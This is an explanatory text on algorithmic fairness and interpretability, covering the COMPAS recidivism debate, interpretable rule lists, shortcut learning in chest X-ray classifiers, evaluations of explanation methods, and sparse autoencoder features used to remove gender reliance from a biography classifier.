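ProPublica emphasised the first two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who did, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

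Northpointe disputed each of ProPublica's claims of racial bias, but it used a different definition of fairness, as Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) point out in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. Its reply appealed to "accuracy equity", which roughly means that the score ranks people equally well in both groups, and "predictive parity", which roughly means that a high score implies the same chance of reoffending in both. ProPublica's own figures largely support the reply. The third row is close to equal, and the score put a random pair of defendants in the right order about 62% of the time for each race.

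The two definitions conflict because the groups had different reoffending rates, 51.4% for Black defendants and 39.4% for white. Call this rate $p$. Let $v$ be the share of higher-risk labels that turn out right, and $m$ the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. Then the share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk label must be:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times (1-m)$$

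Suppose the score were equally reliable for both races, with $v$ at 60% and $m$ at 38%. The false positive rate would still be about 44% for Black defendants and 27% for white ones. No score can equalise $v$, $m$ and the false positive rate across the two groups unless their reoffending rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

But those rates may themselves be unfair, because an arrest is a proxy for a crime, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that measured crime also reflects heavier scrutiny of some groups. If police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, a score could predict arrests perfectly and still exaggerate the risk that Black defendants pose. The health researchers could check spending against blood tests, but the county has no comparable record of crimes that didn't lead to an arrest.

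### Auditing a secret formula

ProPublica also ran a regression that held age, sex, prior crimes, the type of charge and later reoffending constant. It found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. The reporters couldn't check this result against the formula. According to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, Northpointe declined to share its calculations but disclosed that education and employment were among the factors.

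Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct part of the formula. According to the documentation, the raw score behind the 1-to-10 rating is a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and several subscales built from the questionnaire. Only the two ages can lower the score. The lowest raw score at each age should therefore belong to someone with no earlier arrests and nothing on the subscales that raises it. In a plot of everyone's raw score against age, the lower edge of the points shows the effect of age.

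The reconstructed score falls by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, 0.032 a year up to about 50, and 0.021 a year after that, so the formula is not linear in age. The method assumes that people with the lowest possible subscale scores exist at most ages. The researchers could roughly check this for criminal history, but they had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use.

They argue that the bend invalidates ProPublica's regression because it assumed a straight line, but ProPublica's published table puts defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). Bands have a similar weakness, because the regression treats everyone in a band as the same age. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, and both fall in the middle band. On the reconstructed curve, a 27-year-old scores about 0.34 points higher than a 33-year-old,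 and the regression could attribute some of that difference to race.

After subtracting the age effect, Rudin and colleagues trained several models to predict the rest of the score. The best had a typical error of 0.506 with race as an input and 0.520 without it. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once you account for age and criminal history. The small difference in error is reasonable evidence against a large direct effect of race, but weaker evidence about proxies, because a question about finding work could strongly affect the score while being only loosely related to race. They also had trouble explaining the remaining score from criminal history, which suggests that the missing answers matter or that the records contain errors.

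In another audit, Tan, Caruana and colleagues trained a generalized additive model to imitate COMPAS so that they could read its curves. This is the type of model, a sum of curves, that Caruana's group applied to pneumonia. Rudin and colleagues think it was probably the right type, but object that it lacked many of COMPAS's inputs. Suppose young defendants are more often out of work, and COMPAS adds points for unemployment. An imitation without the employment answers would add those points to its age curve. The curve would then misrepresent how COMPAS treats age, even if the imitation predicted the scores well.

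*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) states that ProPublica's findings "were not validated". This is a fair description of the regression, but anyone can recalculate the error rates from the published counts. Rudin and colleagues object that the error rates don't account for age or criminal history. To illustrate, they tried a rule that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants because they were younger. In their abstract, they call such a rule as "unfair" as COMPAS, but the gap for COMPAS in ProPublica's table is 21 points, and they acknowledge later in the paper that COMPAS seems worse.

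### A three-rule alternative

COMPAS is a central example in Rudin's argument against using opaque models for high-stakes decisions and explaining them afterwards. Rudin observes that the score is opaque because it is secret. Judging by its documentation, it would be an interpretable model if Northpointe published it.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one error. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, lost his chance of parole because of a miscalculated score. He later found the wrong entry on his form but couldn't show that it had affected the result. Rudin and colleagues also found people with long records and very low scores, but couldn't tell whether these scores were errors. One person had 40 prior charges, including attempted armed robbery, and the lowest possible rating for violence.

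Judges can also misunderstand what a secret score covers. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so a defendant with no earlier record who was accused of kidnapping got the lowest risk rating. Judges are supposed to consider the charge separately, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

Rudin's proposed alternative is a model short enough to memorise. CORELS, an algorithm by Angelino, Rudin and colleagues, produced this one from the Broward County data:

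1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the rule list that minimises a combination of errors and length:

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

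With $\lambda$ at 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS uses mathematical bounds to rule out most of them without testing each one. It found the best list for these data and proved that it was the best in under a minute.

Rudin reports that the list is as accurate as COMPAS, with similar rates of each kind of error. But COMPAS doesn't set a very high standard. By ProPublica's counts, it was right for 65% of defendants, if medium and high scores are treated as predictions of an arrest. Predicting that nobody would be arrested would have been right for 55%.

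The list's problems are easy to see. A 19-year-old man with no criminal record gets the same prediction as someone with ten prior offences, and his lawyer could point this out in court. But the list wouldn't remove the racial gap. Rudin and colleagues say that a very simple model of age and prior offences is just as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. With the list, people can see where the gap comes from and argue about whether courts should use age at all.

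Rudin suggests forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. One objection is that companies won't invest in models they have to publish. Rudin and colleagues reply that academics already build criminal justice models just as good as the companies', at no cost to the courts.

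### How simplifying can create a reason to discriminate

A simple model has to leave out information, which can hurt a disadvantaged group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove two theorems about this in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*. They consider a college or employer choosing among applicants whose true merit depends on their characteristics but not on their group. One group is disadvantaged, meaning that the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants rises with every step up in merit. A simple model puts applicants of different merit into one category and gives them all the category's average.

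One of their examples is a college that stops reading admissions essays. Here it is with invented numbers:

| Grades | Essay | True merit | Advantaged applicants | Disadvantaged applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| Strong | Weak | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Weak | Strong | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Weak | Weak | 10 | 20 | 60 |

When the college reads the essays, knowing an applicant's group doesn't help predict merit any further. Anyone with strong grades and a strong essay has a merit of 90. Without the essays, all 80 applicants with strong grades get the same score, 75. But the advantaged applicants among them have an average merit of 76.7 and the disadvantaged ones 70, because a smaller share of the disadvantaged wrote strong essays.

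The college now has a reason to use group membership. If it fills 60 places by grades alone, disadvantaged applicants get about 25% of them. If it also uses group membership, it gives all 60 places to advantaged applicants, and the average merit of its students rises from 75 to 76.7. One of the theorems is that this incentive always appears when a model ignores group membership and merges applicants of different merit, provided the disadvantage has the form described above.

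Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this to an experiment on hiring. To help people with convictions, some places in the United States barred employers from asking applicants about criminal records. Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks then grew. One interpretation is that employers who couldn't see the record used race to guess at it.

The other theorem is that for every simple rule, there is a more complicated one that is better for both merit and the disadvantaged group. Suppose the college has 45 places. Admitting by grades alone gives an average merit of 75 and about 25% disadvantaged students. The college could instead admit the ten disadvantaged applicants with strong grades and strong essays first, then fill the other 35 places at random from the remaining applicants with strong grades. Average merit then rises to 76.7, and disadvantaged students get a third of the places.

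The full model is not necessarily fairer than the simple one. The improved rule gives disadvantaged applicants a special chance to show their strengths, which requires using group membership, and the law may forbid that. If the college read everyone's essay and admitted the best 50 applicants, their average merit would be 90, but only 20% would be disadvantaged, a smaller share than with grades alone. Kleinberg and Mullainathan themselves give a similar example.

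The results also require more than a difference in averages between groups. In another of their examples, the group with the lower average has fewer people with an important strength but more people with a minor one. Dropping the minor strength from the model then creates a reason to favour the lower-average group. The theorems apply to models that sort people into categories, such as short decision trees and rule lists, so they don't directly cover a model like Caruana's, which can keep every input variable and add up their effects.

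### How much accuracy a simple model loses

Rudin's argument that interpretable models often lose no accuracy can serve as a reply to Kleinberg and Mullainathan, though it wasn't written as one. Their theorems prove that simplifying does some harm, but not how much. If essays barely affected merit, so that applicants with strong grades were worth 76 with a strong essay and 73 with a weak one, the two groups would average 75 and 74.5. The college would then have only a very small reason to discriminate.

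The reply is incomplete, though, because Rudin compares simple models with the best complicated models available, while the theorems compare simple models with the truth. A rule list and a 137-item questionnaire can be equally accurate because they miss the same things.

ProPublica's counts suggest that COMPAS already creates the kind of incentive Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe. Among defendants with low scores, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants reoffended. Someone who cared only about predicting arrests could therefore do better by adding race, which would raise Black defendants' scores. Part of the difference may come from policing, and part may come from ProPublica's grouping of ten ratings into two categories, which is itself a simplification.

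## Medical image classifiers that read the wrong signal

The risk scores for patients and defendants used named inputs, such as asthma or age at first arrest. A network that classifies X-rays gets only the brightness of each pixel, so it has no asthma term for a doctor to find. Researchers have still found several of these networks relying on something other than disease, such as which hospital took the X-ray. The first sign was usually that a network performed worse on another hospital's X-rays. Post hoc explanations then helped show what the networks were using, but in experiments they have helped much less when people didn't already know what to look for.

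### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's network of hospitals. They trained a neural network on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) was 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

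The network scored 0.931 on the mixture of patients from both hospitals, but only 0.733 on NIH patients alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone. It can only have done better on the mixture by correctly comparing patients from different hospitals.

Those comparisons were easy. Mount Sinai's records marked 34.2% of X-rays as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker, and its labels also counted cases where the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Going by these rates, about 92% of the pneumonia X-rays in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the others did. Suppose you ignore the pictures and rank every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, counting ties as half right:

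$$\text{AUC} \approx 0.92 \times 0.80 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.92 \times 0.20 + 0.08 \times 0.80) = 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 from the actual data. To check that the network was using this difference, they built five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
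|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on its own test and the worse it did on the X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but the pattern is consistent.

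The researchers also trained a network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. A heat map showed that it had learned to spot a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token wouldn't have helped much, because when the researchers divided each image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% confidence. Scanner settings and image compression may leave traces throughout an image.

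Training on data from a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test X-rays from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). When the researchers looked through the images afterwards, they found differences that anyone could have seen: the emergency department's scanners came from a different manufacturer, and its X-rays were stored with black and white reversed.

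In this study, the shortcut clearly inflated the test score, but whether it made the network worse is less clear. At Indiana, networks trained on data from only one hospital scored 0.725 and 0.756, while the network trained on data from both scored 0.815. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. Still, a hospital that bought the network because of its 0.931 test score would have been misled.

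Some shortcuts would work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Zech and colleagues warn that such a network might miss patients in an emergency department who don't have a tube yet. The asthma pattern was dangerous for the same reason, since it also depended on the treatment patients had received.

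### COVID-19 detectors and worst-case confounding

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the lettering on the X-rays, therefore predicted the disease perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) calls this near worst-case confounding.

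The researchers trained networks in the same way on 408 positive images from a public collection, gathered from journal articles and websites, and negative images from the NIH collection. The networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. The researchers had expected fewer problems if the positive and negative images both came from the Valencia region, but networks trained on those images also did well on held-out images from the same source and badly on the other collection.

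The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They did this to test whether the positive images from journals simply showed more obvious disease. Simpler models, including logistic regression, did no better. The logistic regression wasn't usefully interpretable, because its inputs were 1,024 numbers that another network had extracted from each image.

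To find out what the networks were using, they made saliency maps, which are heat maps that give each pixel a score for its influence on the prediction. For pixel $i$ of an X-ray $x$, their method calculates

$$\phi_i(x) = \text{average of } (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $x'$ is a COVID-negative image from the training data and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The method blends the two images, measures how much a small change to the pixel would change the network's output $f$, and multiplies this by the difference between the images at that pixel. It then averages over many choices of $x'$ and $\alpha$.

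The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers then trained a different kind of network to redraw negative X-rays so that they would pass for positive ones, and positive X-rays so that they would pass for negative ones. This network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but it often changed the markers and image borders too.

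The most direct evidence came from editing the X-rays. When the researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The log-odds for the positive image fell by 5.63. Almost none of 1,000 random swaps of same-sized patches had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they tended to be in the positive ones, raised its log-odds by 6.57. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the network used the cues but don't measure how much it relied on them overall.

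According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the researchers worked, the team suspected a shortcut before making any maps, because the way the data had been assembled meant the networks might be learning to recognise its source. The explanations filled in the details. Janizek warned that such a system can seem to behave well if you look at only a handful of X-rays. DeGrave thought that clinical use of these networks was rare or nonexistent. There was evidence that several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, but perhaps only for research.

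*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) found much the same with three published designs, including COVID-Net. All had AUCs above 0.93 on test images from their own collection but did much worse on outside images. A clinical review of 500 heat maps found that the networks commonly focused on bones and soft tissue instead of the cloudy lung areas typical of COVID-19.

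A model can perform more consistently across data sources, but its scores may be lower. The model in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) had an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from the same source as its training data and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside collections. It detected only about half of the COVID-19 cases at the threshold its developers chose.

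A network can keep its score on outside data and still rely on a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals too. If men are more likely than women to test positive at both the original and the new hospitals, a network could use sex as a proxy for COVID-19 and still pass the outside test. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They didn't measure this directly, but inferred it from the half of that performance that disappeared on outside data and the shortcuts that could have survived.

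Training can sometimes remove a known shortcut. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trained a network to detect pneumonia while ignoring whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The network did better on another hospital's patients than one with standard training. But someone had to know that the view mattered. The approach also fails when every positive image comes from one collection and every negative image from another, because a network that ignores the source must then ignore the diagnosis too.

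### Recognising race from an X-ray

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' recorded race from X-rays and other scans. The networks were highly accurate, although radiologists can't identify race by looking at these images. A radiologist can see at once that something is wrong when a heat map centres on a metal token, but people can't check this pattern in the same way.

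The researchers tested several possible explanations, including body size, tissue density and different rates of disease, but none accounted for the result. They also couldn't trace the result to one part of the body. The networks still worked after the researchers filtered out so much detail that a person could hardly tell the images were X-rays.

This doesn't prove that networks trained to diagnose disease use race. But if race and diagnosis are associated in the training records, a network could learn to use race as a proxy, and there would be no race variable to delete. A heat map might highlight the right pixels without anyone recognising what they reveal. People could still compare the network's errors across racial groups if they have the patients' recorded race.

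### The wolf in the snow

The best-known demonstration of post hoc explanation uses photographs of wolves and huskies. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on pictures in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies didn't. They then explained its predictions with their method, LIME, which divides a photograph into patches, hides different combinations of them and records how the prediction changes. LIME fits a weighted sum to these results, and the weights show which patches mattered most. For a husky that the classifier had mistaken for a wolf, those patches showed snow.

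Adebayo and colleagues point out that examples like the wolf classifier suggested explanations were good at exposing spurious signals, while other studies found that people struggled to use them for this. The wolf example is easy because the snow is visible in the photograph and anyone can see that snow doesn't make a dog a wolf. Rudin also objects that an explanation can misdescribe the model.

Adebayo and colleagues distinguish two situations that researchers tend to conflate in such demonstrations. An investigator who already suspects a particular signal, such as a hospital tag, can choose images that contain it and check whether the explanation points to it. When the signal is unknown, the investigator has a finished model and some images, and may never look at one with the tag.

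### Planting a signal and trying to find it

They tested both situations with planted signals, so that they knew the right answer. Their networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, and identified dog breeds. In one version, they added a hospital's initials to every hand X-ray from the pre-pubertal age group. In others, the signal was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

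A network trained on such pictures might still ignore the signal. The researchers therefore measured how often adding it changed the prediction to $j$, the class that the signal marked:

$$\text{spurious score} = P(\text{prediction is } j \text{ with the signal} \mid \text{prediction was not } j \text{ without it})$$

If the tag changes the network's answer to "pre-puberty" for 900 out of 1,000 X-rays, the score is 0.9. A network counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

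They then compared explanations of the two kinds of network, using three measures:

- The *known spurious signal detection measure* takes a spurious network and an image containing the signal, and compares the explanation with an ideal one that points only to the signal. A high value is good.
- The *cause-for-concern measure* compares a spurious network's explanation with a normal network's on images without the signal. A high value is bad, because someone looking at ordinary images would have no reason to worry.
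- The *false alarm measure* makes the same comparison on images with the signal. A high value is bad here too, because the explanation makes a normal network look like a spurious one.

For heat maps, the measures use a standard visual similarity score, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table shows the results of four heat-map methods on the hand X-rays.

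| Method | Tag: known signal | Tag: cause for concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

All four methods could point to a tag but not to a blur. Guided backpropagation was the best at finding the tag, but it also produced the most misleading maps for networks that didn't use the tag. The other methods also highlighted the tag to some extent in normal networks, so a highlighted tag doesn't prove that the network relies on it.

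The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that nobody would notice an unknown tag from the maps. But a similarity of 0.37 is weak on their own scale, so the maps from spurious and normal networks looked quite different. An engineer with only one network can't make this comparison, though, and couldn't tell from a difference between two maps what was wrong.

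The researchers also tested a method called concept activation. The user collects pictures of a concept, such as a hospital tag, and trains a linear classifier to recognise them from the network's internal activity. This gives a direction for the concept, like the gender direction in a word embedding, and the method measures how moving along it affects the prediction. The method detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it struggled with blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the finger joints and wrist, the results for spurious and normal networks were not significantly different, so the user has to think of testing for the tag to detect it.

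A third approach ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. It can expose the tag if the user chooses a tagged X-ray and notices that the most influential training images also have tags. The researchers also tried an automatic alternative, which cuts images into segments and treats each segment as a possible concept. It isolated the tag as a separate segment in only 25% of examples, and it didn't work for stripes or blur.

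### What 200 people made of the explanations

In the study with 200 participants, people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious signals. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
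|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or concepts rated the spurious model 3, one point lower than the normal one. The explanations may therefore have raised some doubt, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and no unwarned group rejected the model. Only people who had both a warning and concept activation gave it a median of 2, and only when the spurious signal was visible. They also rated the normal model only 3.

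Only 51 of the participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and the pictures were of dogs, so radiologists looking at X-rays might do better or worse. The study also doesn't show that interpretable models would have solved the problem, since people can miss faults in those too.

### Information that people can't see

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* tests whether explanations contain any evidence of a spurious signal, even if people don't notice it, by replacing the human judge with a trained classifier. For each planted signal, the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on simple pictures of shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested whether it could tell which kind of network the remaining explanations came from.

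The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps, 80% to 89% with influential training images and 71% to 74% with concepts, compared with 50% for guessing. It was often right even when the picture didn't contain the signal. When those pictures came from the class that the signal marked, it was right 84% to 90% of the time with heat maps.

The paper also criticises Adebayo's measures. In a toy example, heat maps of pure noise scored above 0.96 on all three, so a high value on the first measure doesn't guarantee that an explanation is useful. But the paper is only a partial reply to Adebayo, because to train the classifier, the researchers needed 140 networks that they already knew to be spurious or normal, and a separate set for each signal. A hospital with one network and an unknown problem wouldn't have such a set.

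### Searching for unlabelled concepts

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to find a spurious concept in a trained image classifier without anyone naming it first. The method breaks the network's internal activity into simpler parts, as sparse autoencoders do for language models, and then looks for suspicious parts in the network's mistakes.

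One of their tests uses pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matches the bird. A network that relies on the background will tend to miss a waterbird standing in a forest. The method works as follows:

1. It takes the images that the network classified as waterbirds, cuts them into patches and finds ten recurring patterns in the network's activity. These are the candidate concepts, and one might be open water.
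2. For each misclassified image, it calculates a change to the network's internal activity that would push the prediction towards the right answer.
3. It checks which concepts this change switches on or off.

The score for each concept is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{net share of missed waterbirds where it switches on} + \text{net share of false waterbirds where it switches off})$$

A waterbird in a forest already has a waterbird's beak and feet, so adding water to the image would shift the network's prediction toward "waterbird". For a landbird by the sea, removing the water would shift the prediction toward "landbird". Concepts that scored above 0.55 were mostly background, and the researchers suppressed those concepts without retraining the network.

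Suppressing the selected concepts raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 45.9% to 63.8%, whereas suppressing the same number at random gave 43.7%. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious signal was gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. On coloured digits, it fell from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on which images the researchers used to look for concepts. They suspect that colour and shape were too entangled to separate.

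Methods that use labels for the spurious signal and retrain the network do far better. They reach 87% to 93% for the worst group of birds and 81% to 89% for the worst group of faces, though the bird results came from a larger network. Vitry and colleagues present their own method as a check to run before deciding whether to retrain.

A person still has to interpret the concepts. The concepts for open water and dense vegetation were obvious. On the faces, though, the method picked out patches of hair, lips and eye make-up, and none of the concepts matched gender closely. Someone who didn't already suspect gender might not have thought of it.

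The method also relies on the model's mistakes. The COVID-19 networks made few on their own test images, where the source of an X-ray always matched the correct diagnosis. Finding enough informative errors would probably have required X-rays from another hospital, and testing on those had already shown that something was wrong.

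## Reading features inside language models: biographies and clinical notes

Vitry and colleagues looked for spurious concepts through an image classifier's mistakes. Researchers who study language models have tried to read such concepts directly from the "features" that sparse autoencoders find. In one experiment, researchers read these features and removed most of a small classifier's reliance on gender. In another, a feature for Black patients also responded to cocaine use and imprisonment, but deleting it and similar features hardly changed the model's answers to realistic medical questions.

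### Why single neurons are hard to read

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). A neuron is one position in such a list. Most neurons seem to respond to a mixture of things rather than to one concept, which makes it hard to inspect a language model the way Caruana's team inspected the curves of its pneumonia model. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes one neuron in Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million adjustable numbers. The neuron seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to anything containing a capital letter or a number. The researchers couldn't tell whether it would help identify a person's gender or their profession.

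The usual explanation is superposition. A network may need more concepts than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction that involves several neurons at once. Here is a toy network that fits three concepts into two neurons:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron has the same value for B and C, so you can't tell them apart from that neuron alone. But if you know the three directions, you can read the activity (−0.5, 0.87) as "concept B, at strength 1". The arrangement works only if few concepts are active at a time. When all three are active at equal strength, they add up to zero and the information is lost.

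### Rewriting activity as features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find these directions without anyone naming the concepts first. It breaks the first network's activity $x$, a list of numbers, into a sum:

$$x = f_1(x)\,v_1 + f_2(x)\,v_2 + \dots + f_n(x)\,v_n + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is the direction of one feature, much like the gender direction in a word embedding, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is. The term $b$ is the same for every input, and the error $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the features do not reproduce. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders for many places in Pythia-70M, each with 64 times as many features as neurons. The average number of features active at once ranged from 3 to 215, depending on the place.

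If $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction without the error, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\| + \lambda\,(|f_1| + |f_2| + \dots + |f_n|)$$

The first term is the distance between the real activity and the reconstruction. The second penalizes active features, which pushes the autoencoder to use only a few of them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Neither part of the training objective measures whether a feature makes sense to a person, and the penalty can favour features that mix concepts. Suppose "red" and "triangle" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text about a red triangle activates both at strength 1. Two separate features add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single "red triangle" feature, pointing halfway between them, reproduces the same activity at a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, so it adds only about 1.41. *Attribution-Guided Distillation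 of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists this as a known fault when two things often occur together. It also describes the opposite problem, in which a larger autoencoder splits a concept into many narrower versions instead of finding new ones. Both problems make stereotypes harder to remove. If women and nursing share a feature, deleting the gender also deletes the profession. If gender is split among fifty features, someone has to find them all.

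Another limitation is that no feature describes what the error contains. In Pythia-70M, the error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activity.

Features are still much easier to understand than neurons. Marks and colleagues asked members of an online group for machine-learning researchers to rate how understandable individual neurons and features were, from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6 and randomly chosen features 52.8. Among those that mattered most to a classifier of biographies, neurons averaged 36.0 and features 81.5.

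### Deleting features from a biography classifier

That classifier was built to test whether a person could remove an unwanted pattern by reading features. Its training data contained only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The COVID-19 networks had the same problem with the source of their X-rays. Most methods for fixing a spurious pattern need some labelled examples in which the pattern fails, such as male nurses, but the biographies included none.

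The classifier took a weighted sum of the activity in Pythia-70M's second-to-last layer, averaged over the biography. Marks and colleagues then applied a method they call SHIFT:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's loss on the training biographies, and keep the features with large effects. There were 67.
2. Read each one, by looking at the text that activates it most and at the words that become more or less likely when someone deletes it.
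3. Delete the features that seem irrelevant to profession, by setting their activity to zero. The researchers deleted 55.
4. Optionally, retrain the weighted sum on the same biographies with those features gone.

Deleting every feature separately to measure its effect would take too long, so the first step uses an approximation. If a feature has activity $a$ and the loss is $m$, then

$$m(\text{feature deleted}) - m(\text{feature kept}) \approx -a \times \left(\text{average slope of } m \text{ as the activity goes from } 0 \text{ to } a\right)$$

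The slope measures how fast the loss changes with the feature's activity, and a program can calculate it for many features at once. The researchers averaged it over ten points.

Many of the 67 features detected gendered pronouns or names. One responded to words about women in women's biographies and made the model more likely to predict "husband" and "née", so the researchers deleted it. They kept one that responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

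The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, "gender accuracy" is how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. The ideal is 50%. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
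|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Delete 55 features a person judged irrelevant | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrain | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Delete the 55 features that most affect gender accuracy | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Delete 55 neurons, chosen with the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Train on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

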